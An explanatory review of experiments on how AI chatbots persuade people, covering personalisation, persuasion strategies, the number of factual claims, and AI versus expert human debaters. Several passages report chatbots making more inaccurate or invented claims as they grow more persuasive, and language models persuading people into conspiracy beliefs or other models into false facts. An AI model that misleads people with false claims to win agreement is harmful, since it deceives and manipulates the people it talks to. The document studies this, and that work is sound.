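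A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* examined chatbots that recommend a service. According to beppegrillo.it, the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, the researchers kept the recommendation the same but varied how well its wording matched the user's moral values. When the wording matched better, users were more likely to accept the recommendation and willing to pay more for the service, especially if they had definite political convictions. They also felt that the chatbot understood them better, which made the recommendation more effective. The blog doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the difference, so its account is evidence only that matching helped, not of how much.

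Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from customising messages to the reader. They ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on the role of teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. Every persuasive message argued against the participant's existing view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written for them using their answers from the start of the survey. Most of the persuasive strategies, customised or not, moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control group. They also cite *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), which likewise found little gain from customisation.

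### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when we consider how small an effect each experiment could detect. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences between strategies of more than about 1.5 points, which is small on their scale but about half the effect of a typical message in their experiments. They could therefore have missed an improvement if customisation had made the messages a quarter more persuasive. A modest gain would be compatible with both their result and the wide confidence interval for GPT-4's debates. It would also fit the results of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which measured an average gain of 0.43 percentage points from personalisation across 19 models.

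The 81.2% figure exaggerates the benefit of personal data because it compares personalised GPT-4 with human opponents. Most people who debated GPT-4 recognised that they were facing an AI system, and those who thought so shifted further towards their opponent's side. Tomaino's experiments suggest that this belief may be partly responsible for the shift. When Salvi and colleagues took the belief into account, the advantage fell from 81.2% to 70.2%. The belief matters less for the 49% figure, because participants in both groups debated GPT-4.

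The study of chatbot recommendations compared wording that matched the user's values with wording that matched them less well. In an invented example, a generic recommendation persuades 50 people in a hundred, a matched one 52 and a poorly matched one 44. An experiment comparing the last two would find an eight-point difference, but a company already using the generic recommendation would gain only two points by switching to the matched one. Argyle and colleagues compared customised messages with generic ones, which is the comparison a persuader needs when deciding whether to collect personal data.

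The outcomes differ as well. People choosing a service may have no prior opinion about it, whereas most Americans already have one about immigration. In the debates, personalised GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was statistically significant for topics on which people held weak or moderate opinions, but not for topics on which they held strong ones. This isn't good evidence that the advantage depends on opinion strength, because the estimate for the strong-opinion topics was still 64.2%, and its confidence interval is wide (−14.7% to 216.1%) because those topics made up only a third of the debates.

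The difference in task is harder to rule out. Salvi and colleagues tested personalisation in a conversation, where GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. Argyle and colleagues tested it in single messages and did not customise their conversations. Knowing which argument will appeal to someone is probably more useful to a debater who has room for only a few sentences than to a writer who can include several arguments.

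Some evidence suggests that the two experiments personalised different things. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary debates, and they suspect that the personal information led it to raise different issues. Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, and the summaries were much the same for customised and generic messages, even though the full texts differed. One-sentence summaries could miss changes in the supporting arguments, and nobody has directly tested the explanation for GPT-4's success in the debates. But if both observations are right, personalisation helped when it changed which arguments people heard and did little when it mainly changed their presentation.

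## The case that content and strategy persuade together

An AI persuader that learns something new about a person can change its arguments, tone and tactics in the same reply. Vonschallen and colleagues argue that researchers should study all three together, and their *Knowledge-based Persuasion Model* describes how the parts might fit.

### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

The theory is about generative social agents, which are chatbots, avatars and robots that compose their own replies. In older experiments with persuasive robots, researchers usually wrote the robot's lines in advance or operated it by remote control, so they could change one line and see how people reacted. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so researchers can't control exactly what it says. The theory starts from what they can control, which is the information the model has.

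In this theory, an agent's *knowledge* is all the information it can draw on, whether from its training or its instructions. It covers the agent itself (such as the role and personality it should adopt), the user (such as their age or what they said last week), and the situation (including facts about the topic).

This information shapes what the agent says and how it says it. For example, an agent with a record of someone's promise to give blood in May can remind them of it, and an agent with donor figures can point to what other people do. The agent's behaviour then affects what the user thinks of the message and of the agent, and together these opinions determine whether the user's feelings, beliefs or actions change. Vonschallen and colleagues add that the setting, from the difficulty of the task to the temperature of the room, influences the whole process.

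Vonschallen and colleagues also note that single message features usually have small effects, and conclude that persuasive behaviour should be understood as "the combined expression of multiple message characteristics and persuasive strategies". They cite O'Keefe and Hoeken's 2021 review for the small effects. The review supports that claim but didn't compare combinations of features with single ones, so the conclusion about combinations is Vonschallen and colleagues' own.

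### One fact, two strategies

Content and strategy likely depend on each other. A writer can't appeal to authority without naming an authority, or point to what other people do without saying who they are and what they did. The same fact can also serve different strategies.

Suppose 4,000 of a town's 100,000 people gave blood last year. One letter says, "Last year 4,000 of your neighbours gave blood. Will you join them?" Another says, "Only 4,000 people in this town gave blood last year, so we're depending on you." The first letter makes giving blood look normal and the second makes it look rare. The blood service also has another fact it could use, that its stocks will last only two days. This suits the second strategy better, because it explains why the service needs the reader now. Here are some invented results for the four possible letters:

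| Share who agree | Fact: 4,000 donors | Fact: two days' stock |
|---|---|---|
| "Join your neighbours" | 58% | 52% |
| "We're depending on you" | 51% | 59% |

Each strategy persuades 55% of readers on average, so comparing only the strategies would show no difference. Comparing only the facts would show a difference of one point. But the two letters in which the fact suits the strategy persuade 58.5% of readers on average, while the other two persuade 51.5%. If persuasion usually worked this way, studies of one feature at a time would miss most of what makes a message persuasive.

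### Conversations that change as they go

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can respond to each objection. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 play a robot trying to persuade an elderly patient to go to a physiotherapy session. They wrote the patient's four lines, in which the patient isn't in the mood, still isn't up for it, has a painful knee, and finally seems to have the flu. They generated 14 versions of the conversation, changing the information in ChatGPT's instructions but keeping the patient's lines the same.

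Vonschallen and colleagues' preprint includes the full text of the version with the most basic instructions. In it, the agent responds to the first refusal by saying that therapy helps recovery and asking what is wrong. When the patient mentions the knee, the agent suggests asking the physiotherapist to adjust the session. When the patient mentions flu, it recommends rest and a later appointment. Both the content and the strategy change with each reply. In all 14 versions, the agent stopped trying to persuade the patient when the patient mentioned flu.

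These conversations show how the agent adapts, but not whether adapting makes it more persuasive, because the patient's lines were fixed and couldn't change in response to what the agent said.

Twenty-seven people rated how persuasive the agent seemed in five of the conversations. They found it more persuasive when its instructions gave it an assertive and expressive personality, and when the instructions included the patient's age and former job. Including the age and job also made the agent seem more assertive and expressive, so these details apparently affected its manner as well as its arguments. Adding the time of day and a description of what physiotherapy does made no significant difference. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that the language model already had information about the benefits of physiotherapy, and the agent mentioned these benefits in 13 of the 14 conversations.

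The ratings are weak evidence about actual persuasion. The raters judged someone else's conversation and had no decision to make. All 27 had received physiotherapy, and 26 described the experience as positive. The researchers also generated only one conversation for each set of instructions, so a rating may reflect the quirks of that conversation. O'Keefe and Hoeken describe the same problem in experiments with one message of each type.

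### The experiment with 113 participants

Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, in *Knowledge is power?*, went further and measured people's decisions. The 113 participants, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, chatted with an agent called Charlie, which ran on GPT-4o-mini and appeared in video clips as a robot. In one task they imagined having six hours to divide between cardio, strength and flexibility training. Charlie then argued for whichever option had received the fewest hours, and participants could change their plan. The other two tasks were about nutrition and investment. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved towards Charlie's option:

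shift = (final amount − initial amount) / (maximum amount − initial amount)

Someone who started with one hour of cardio and ended with five would have a shift of 4/5, or 80%.

All participants talked to an agent with basic instructions. For some, the researchers also gave the agent an outgoing, conscientious, calm, assertive and expressive personality. For others, they gave it the participant's questionnaire answers and earlier conversations, or details of the options, such as what each training plan contained.

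The personality instruction changed several features of the agent's messages. Coders examined 72 of the conversations and found that agents with the added personality recommended a specific division of resources in 48.8% of messages, compared with 31.3% for agents without it. Agents with the personality also asked for the participant's opinion less often (33.9% against 48.2%) and complimented or agreed with the participant more often (40.9% against 30.3%). A researcher using this instruction to test whether assertiveness persuades people would therefore have varied flattery as well.

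This makes it difficult to study a language model one feature at a time, which is a good practical reason to evaluate whole messages or conversations. But it isn't evidence of how persuasive the combination is. If the agent with the added personality did better, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the reason was the direct recommendations, the compliments or both.

On average, participants moved 8.6% of the way towards Charlie's option. The last column below converts the shifts into extra training time for someone who started with one hour out of six.

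| Information added to the basic instructions | Average shift | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 19 minutes |
| Personality | 10.3% | 31 minutes |
| Information about the user | 11.0% | 33 minutes |
| Details of the options | 9.3% | 28 minutes |

In the main analysis, information about the user and details of the options had significant total effects (p = 0.022 and p = 0.046), but personality did not (p = 0.099). Personality may still matter, because participants whose agent had the added personality moved slightly further than those whose agent had details of the options, and the confidence intervals for the three effects overlap almost completely. Vonschallen and colleagues call the personality result inconclusive. They think the sample was too small, and that the language model may already have been outgoing and assertive without the instruction.

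The results also depended on how the researchers measured people's opinions of the messages. When they left out the questions about Charlie's body language, the effect of the option details was no longer significant (p = 0.054), and personality had a significant direct effect on decisions (p = 0.035). All the groups talked to an agent that was trying to persuade them, so the differences between groups are relative effects. The decisions were also hypothetical.

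The experiment has two larger gaps as evidence that content and strategy persuade together. First, the researchers left the agent's behaviour out of their main analysis because they had no reliable way to measure which parts of it affect persuasion, and they again cited O'Keefe and Hoeken on the small effects of single characteristics. So they tested whether information changes people's decisions, but not whether it does so through a combination of content and strategy. Second, they couldn't test whether different types of information work better together. Many participants dropped out, so the researchers filled the main groups first, and only 22 people talked to an agent with more than one type of added information, including seven whose agent had all three types.

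The two studies' results also differ on which information helps. Personality made the physiotherapy agent seem more persuasive and facts about the topic didn't, while in the main analysis of Charlie's conversations the facts had a significant effect and personality didn't. One possible reason is that a language model's training data covers the benefits of physiotherapy, but not a fictional company's products or an invented menu. Without those details, Charlie sometimes recommended smoothies that weren't part of the nutrition plan and made up growth forecasts for the companies. Extra facts may help mainly when the agent doesn't already have them. But the studies also used different language models, tasks and measures, which could also explain the difference.

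### Strategies that work for one claim and fail for another

If a strategy's effectiveness depends on content, the best strategy should vary with the claim. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models in place of people. One model tried to convince another of a false fact, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich, and succeeded if the listener then gave the false answer. When four models chose their own approach, even the most successful struggled to convince its listeners half the time.

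Ju and colleagues then instructed each model to use one of eleven strategies on a copy of itself. The instructions often helped, but different strategies suited different models. For instance, an appeal to scarcity raised Llama 3.1's success rate by 15%, while easy-to-read wording worked particularly well on GPT-4o. The researchers also divided the claims into four subject areas, and in most cases no strategy was best in all four.

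Two of their examples resemble the blood donation letters. GPT-4o accepted the claim about Roth when the message cited scholars and institutes, but not when it gave a long series of arguments. The reverse was true for the claim that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai. The messages differed in content as well as strategy, because the appeal to authority included a study that the other message lacked. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the strategy from that of the invented evidence.

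The finding that no strategy won in all four subject areas isn't very informative, because if all eleven were equally good, the chance of the same one winning in every area would be only (1/11)³, or about 1 in 1,300. Ju and colleagues report that success rates varied sharply between areas, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. But they studied how language models respond to false claims, and people may respond quite differently.

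In a further experiment, they trained three of the models on pairs of their own messages, one that had convinced the listener and one that hadn't. The trained models used a wider range of strategies without being told to, and outperformed the original versions under most of the eleven. This suggests that fitting the strategy to the claim helps, although the training may also have taught the models to invent more convincing evidence.

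### What people say back

Tomaino argues that persuasion research has focused on the message and paid too little attention to what the recipient does during a conversation. In the experiments described earlier, which he ran with S. Jung, people who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded than people who thought they were talking to a person. He does not give the size of the effect.

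These experiments support the idea in the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model that people's opinion of the agent affects how much it persuades them. They also show how hard it is to keep content constant in a conversation. A language model with the same aim replied to both groups, but someone who raises fewer objections gives it less to reply to, so the groups will have read different messages. Tomaino did not set out to vary content or strategy, so his results can't show whether the two strengthen each other.

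### From small features to strong combinations

Small effects of single features don't imply that combinations are powerful. Suppose a story adds three percentage points to the share of people who agree to give blood, and a reminder that they are free to refuse adds four. Together they might add ten points, as in the earlier example. They might also add seven, if their effects add up, or only four, if both work by making readers less defensive and one of them is enough. Experiments that test the story and the reminder separately would give the same results in all three cases, so experiments that combine them are needed to tell which case is true.

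Combinations may not be needed to explain a small relative effect. A letter with statistics and a letter with a story may persuade about equally well because they make the same case for giving blood. In that case, most of their persuasive effect comes from the content they share.

The contrast between weak features and strong strategies does not hold in O'Keefe and Hoeken's data either, because several of their thirty features are strategies. Two examples are storytelling, with an average r of 0.067, and disrupt-then-reframe, with an average of 0.287. Vonschallen and colleagues give disrupt-then-reframe as an example of putting a strategy into practice. If a small average shows that a feature does little by itself, then storytelling must also do little by itself.

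In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the variation in effects is better evidence for the combined view than their small size. Studies use different content, so if a strategy works only with suitable content, its effect should vary between studies, and for most features it does. The amount of variation also limits how much the fit with content could matter. For stories, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Even if content explained all of that variation, and half of the studies had content that suited a story, storytelling would have an average r of about 0.15 in those studies and −0.02 in the others. For humour, the same calculation gives about 0.32 and −0.09. Writers therefore have more reason to consider whether the content suits a joke than whether it suits a story.

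These limits apply to messages that people wrote in advance, with one feature varied at a time. The review doesn't rule out that a chatbot might do better by changing its strategy after every reply.

### What would make the view testable

Vonschallen and colleagues describe their theory as conceptual and say that researchers still have to identify how its parts relate to each other. As it stands, almost any result would fit it. For instance, if an agent with more information about the user were less persuasive, the reason could be the agent's personality, the task, the user's attitude to robots or the physical setting. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance which content suits which strategy, and how much more persuasive the two should be together than expected from their separate effects.

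They would also have to measure what the agent does. This is at least partly possible, because the coders in the experiment with Charlie sorted 1,291 passages into 13 categories and mostly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But counting an agent's tactics after the conversation doesn't show what effect they had. Participants moved further in conversations where Charlie gave more compliments, but as Vonschallen and colleagues point out, Charlie tended to compliment people who had already agreed with it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the agent a strategy and then checking that the agent used it.

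Researchers sometimes can't test a strategy on its own, because an appeal to authority, for example, has to cite an authority. They can instead pair each of several facts with each of several strategies, as in the four blood donation letters. If the same fact does best with every strategy, and by about the same margin, then content and strategy contribute separately and researchers can study them one at a time. The combined view predicts that the best fact will often change with the strategy.

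## The case that information does most of the work

A chatbot may not need to match facts and strategy carefully if it can supply enough facts. On this view, AI systems persuade mainly by making many relevant claims, and a strategy helps only to the extent that it leads the system to make more of them. Storytelling would then persuade less than plain argument, because a story takes up space that could hold evidence.

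The main evidence comes from the experiments with 19 language models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025.

### Eight instructions for persuading people

The experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that argued for that position, and then rated it again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. The chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the experiments measured absolute effects as well as relative ones.

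For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Five others each gave a different strategy: telling stories, showing that other people agreed, using techniques from parliamentary debates, connecting the position with the person's moral values (moral reframing), and drawing out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose among them.

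The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the plain instruction's 8.34. Averaged across the experiments, the information prompt beat the plain instruction by 2.29 points (confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

Of the eight prompts, the one that let the model choose its own mixture of strategies is the closest to the combined view of persuasion. It gained at most those 1.37 points, so letting the model choose was less persuasive than telling it to concentrate on facts. A better mixture may still exist, since a language model may be a poor judge of which strategies to combine.

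The best instruction added only about a fifth of the total effect. The model produced the other four-fifths when it had no strategy to follow, perhaps because language models use facts without being told to.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies may work better for people than for AI systems. If people think a chatbot has no real empathy, for instance, its attempts at listening may not impress them. Deep canvassing also uses the early turns for questions, which leaves fewer turns for argument in a short chat.

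Earlier research found that new information shifts people's views in the direction it supports, largely regardless of what they believed before. The success of the information prompt fits this finding better than it fits theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people resist facts that count against their own side and that a persuader should therefore appeal to their identity or values instead.

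### Model size, training and personal data

The experiments also compared several other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Information prompt instead of plain instruction | 2.29 |
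| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues had trained them all for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, size had no reliable effect. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The later stages of training therefore seem to matter more than size, at least among the leading models of early 2025.

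The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the instructions, trained models on personalised conversations, and used personal data to select replies. None increased persuasion by more than one point.

Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, and conversation moved it 48% and 52% more, respectively. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, but their study could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. Gains of 48% and 52% on their typical effects of 2.5 to 4 points would be between 1.2 and 2.1 points, so the study might have missed them. The advantage of conversation could also come partly from length rather than the exchange itself, because a chat of several turns has room for more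 facts than a 200-word message.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

### Counting the claims

To find out why some conversations persuaded more, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each one, a measure they call information density. The count would include "The waiting list has doubled since 2019" but not "we all deserve better." On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

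The information prompt produced the most claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than ten with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. (An earlier preprint gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) The slope can be fairly precise while the correlation is not, because the slope measures how steeply persuasion rises with the number of claims, while the correlation measures how closely the prompts follow that line. With only eight prompts, the data are compatible with claims accounting for nearly all of the difference between strategies, or hardly any of it.

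In a broader analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used every combination of model, training method, prompt and personalisation. They predicted how many claims each combination would produce, checked how well that number predicted people's opinions, and compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the combinations themselves. By this measure, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all combinations, and 75% among the models that companies had trained. These percentages describe differences between kinds of chatbot, not between individual people, who vary for many other reasons.

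None of this proves that extra claims caused the extra persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, so the prompts caused the differences in opinion. But they didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and a prompt changes many things at once:

effect of a prompt = (effect of one claim × extra claims) + effect of everything else it changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt adds ten claims and raises persuasion by three points, or 0.30 points per claim. If the same prompt also makes the chatbot sound more confident, and confidence accounts for two of those points, each claim adds only 0.10. The slope of 0.30 is the effect of a claim only if everything else the prompts change is unrelated to the number of claims.

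The slope of 0.30 points per claim fits some of the other results but not all of them. The combinations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average conversation. These chatbots made 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and the additional claims would account for about 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points. But when a second model selected the most promising of several possible replies, the openly available models became 2.32 points more persuasive while making only 1.15 more claims. Those claims would account for only 0.35 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better claims or better wording.

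### Taking facts away

A more direct approach is to tell a chatbot to avoid facts. Lin and colleagues did this in experiments on voters (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 people in the American experiment talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots told to avoid facts were less persuasive.

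This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately varied the use of facts. However, a chatbot that has to discuss an election without facts may also seem evasive when asked a direct question. The comparison suggests that facts contribute a good deal to political persuasion, but it doesn't suggest that twenty facts are better than five well-chosen ones.

Experiments on conspiracy theories support the same conclusion. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a chatbot made people believe less in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. The chatbot's instructions included each participant's views, so it could choose facts that answered that person's reasons. Its success may therefore have depended on both the number of facts and how well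 they fitted the person. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the method doesn't require the claims to be true.

People's trust in the chatbot also affects how much its facts persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 correct 2,144 Americans' mistaken beliefs about economic policy. Some participants first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party, which reduced the correction's effect by 28%. The number of claims the model made can't predict this difference unless the warning also changed that number.

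### AI against expert persuaders

If AI systems persuade by supplying more information than a person can, their advantage should shrink when they have to write like a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

In three of the experiments, people discussed British policy by text, without being told whether their partner was human or AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all used the information-based strategy that had worked best in 2025. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary online workers by 4.7, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The 56 debaters, who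 included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They also restricted some of the AI systems to writing messages about as long as the debaters' own, and about as slowly.

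| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase after coaching (1.6 claims, or 54%). The last column compares each group with the AI systems in the same experiment, so its first gap is larger than the difference between the overall averages.

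With the restrictions, the AI systems and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted version. Most of the AI's advantage over skilled people evidently depended on how much it could write and how fast.

It is less clear that the number of claims was the reason. The restrictions also cut the length of each message by about four-fifths and made people wait a minute and a half for a reply. People's ratings changed most on questions about information. They thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 each. But they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by between 6 and 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues mention another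 possibility, that long and rapid messages give people less opportunity to think of objections.

The tie is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so at that rate it should have beaten them by about 3.5 points. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive, or the debaters had some other advantage that made up for the difference.

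The number of claims predicted persuasiveness well across all 13 groups of persuaders and AI systems in the first two experiments (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and better than the number of words did. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the unrestricted AI systems had no clear advantage over people. When they included the restricted AI, people were slightly more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, by 1.4 points, though this could be due to chance (−0.1 to 3.0).

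The human persuaders also reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the ones that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so good storytellers may have chosen stories. Still, the result supports the suspicion that an emphasis on facts suits AI systems better than it suits people, who can't produce nearly as many facts while typing.

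In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, between five and ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

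Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is large, but it doesn't show that information was responsible, since every AI conversation used the same strategy. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on everything, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The gaps were largest for helping participants plan to act and for moving them from small commitments to larger ones, followed by explaining what a donation achieves.

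Another reason for caution is that some of the same researchers had earlier found information-dense conversations less effective at getting people to take political action. They had also found that an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. The instructions for the charity experiment therefore specified one kind of fact that had worked before, instead of as many facts as possible. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

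### More claims and more errors

When chatbots made more claims in the 2025 experiments, a larger proportion of those claims were wrong. The researchers had a language model with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, so most of what the chatbots told people was broadly true.

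The information prompt lowered the proportion of accurate claims made by the most persuasive models. For the newer GPT-4o, the proportion was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The most persuasive combinations produced nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30% of 22.5), compared with about one (16% of 5.6) in the average conversation.

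More advanced models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a far smaller model. GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older, was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

Errors could make a chatbot more persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one, or they could be a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). But its proportion of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of the effect of lying. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among chatbots that made the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive.

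People didn't seem to penalise the errors. In the experiments with expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had made things up (r = 0.05). A company that trains a chatbot only to persuade therefore can't rely on its audience to penalise false claims.

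### One feature or several

Adding claims to a message changes its content as well as the number of claims. If the blood service's letter adds that hospitals need blood every day and that a donation takes less than an hour, it gains a reason to give and an answer to a worry about time. Adding two different claims would produce the same count but quite a different letter. The number of claims looks like a single message feature because researchers can count it without asking readers how they felt. It also resembles the amount of evidence, one of the two features in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review whose prediction interval lay entirely above zero, but adding evidence changes the content too.

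The information prompt is also a strategy, because it specifies what kind of content the model should choose. When it persuaded more than the storytelling prompt, both the strategy and the content differed between the two groups of participants. The experiments therefore show that a strategy of giving facts, together with the facts the model chose, persuaded more than the other strategies with their content, but not that content matters and strategy doesn't.

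How much the number of claims itself matters depends on why it predicts persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that each claim may add a little persuasion of its own, in which case a persuader should keep adding relevant claims for as long as the other person keeps reading.

Alternatively, more claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the person. Suppose there are ten reasons to support a policy, and only one would change a particular reader's mind. A chatbot that gives three reasons at random has a 30% chance of including the right one, and a chatbot that gives nine has a 90% chance. A persuader who already knew the right reason would need to give only that one. Making many claims would then achieve much of the effect of personalisation without any personal data, which might be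 why personal data added so little in the 2025 experiments.

Finally, people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging each one. This would be persuasion by the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model, even though the conversation is full of facts. Nine weak arguments would then work about as well as nine good ones, at least on people who don't examine them closely.

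## Whether message features add up when combined

Small effects may be worth having if a writer can combine several of them. O'Keefe and Hoeken imagine a writer who hopes that a two-sided, gain-framed story will be far more persuasive than a one-sided, loss-framed message without a story, although each of the three features does little alone. They warn that this isn't guaranteed. The effects might add up, but they might also overlap or strengthen each other.

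### Adding, overlapping and strengthening

Researchers describe the possibilities for two features with the equation

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

For the blood service's letters, y is the percentage of readers who agree to give blood. The value of x₁ is 1 if the letter tells a story and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ works the same way for a reminder that the reader is free to refuse. If the letter has neither feature, the percentage who agree is a. The story alone adds b₁ percentage points, and the reminder alone adds b₂. The interaction, b₁₂, is added only when the letter has both features, because x₁x₂ is otherwise zero.

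Suppose again that the story adds three points and the reminder four, and that 50% of readers agree after a plain letter. The result for a letter with both features then depends on b₁₂:

| b₁₂ | Share who agree with both features | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | The features strengthen each other |
| 0 | 57% | The effects add up |
| −3 | 54% | The features overlap, and the story adds nothing to the reminder |
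| −9 | 48% | The features conflict, and the letter does worse than a plain one |

To calculate b₁₂, an experimenter needs results for all four letters:

b₁₂ = both − story only − reminder only + neither

In the earlier example of two facts and two strategies, this gives 59 − 51 − 52 + 58, or 14 points, even though the two strategies were equally persuasive on average.

Comparing only "both" with "neither" gives the sum of b₁, b₂ and b₁₂ without separating them. For example, *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with security warnings that differed in how threatening they were and how much they stood out. Warnings that were high on both produced more fear and stronger intentions than warnings that were low on both. That difference alone would fit any of the first three rows of the table.

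The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose 80% of readers agree after a plain letter, and each feature multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. One feature raises the share to 85.7%, and two raise it to 90%. The features don't interact on the odds scale, but together they add 10 percentage points instead of the 11.4 you get by summing their separate effects, so b₁₂ is −1.4. A small negative interaction may therefore mean only that few people were left to persuade.

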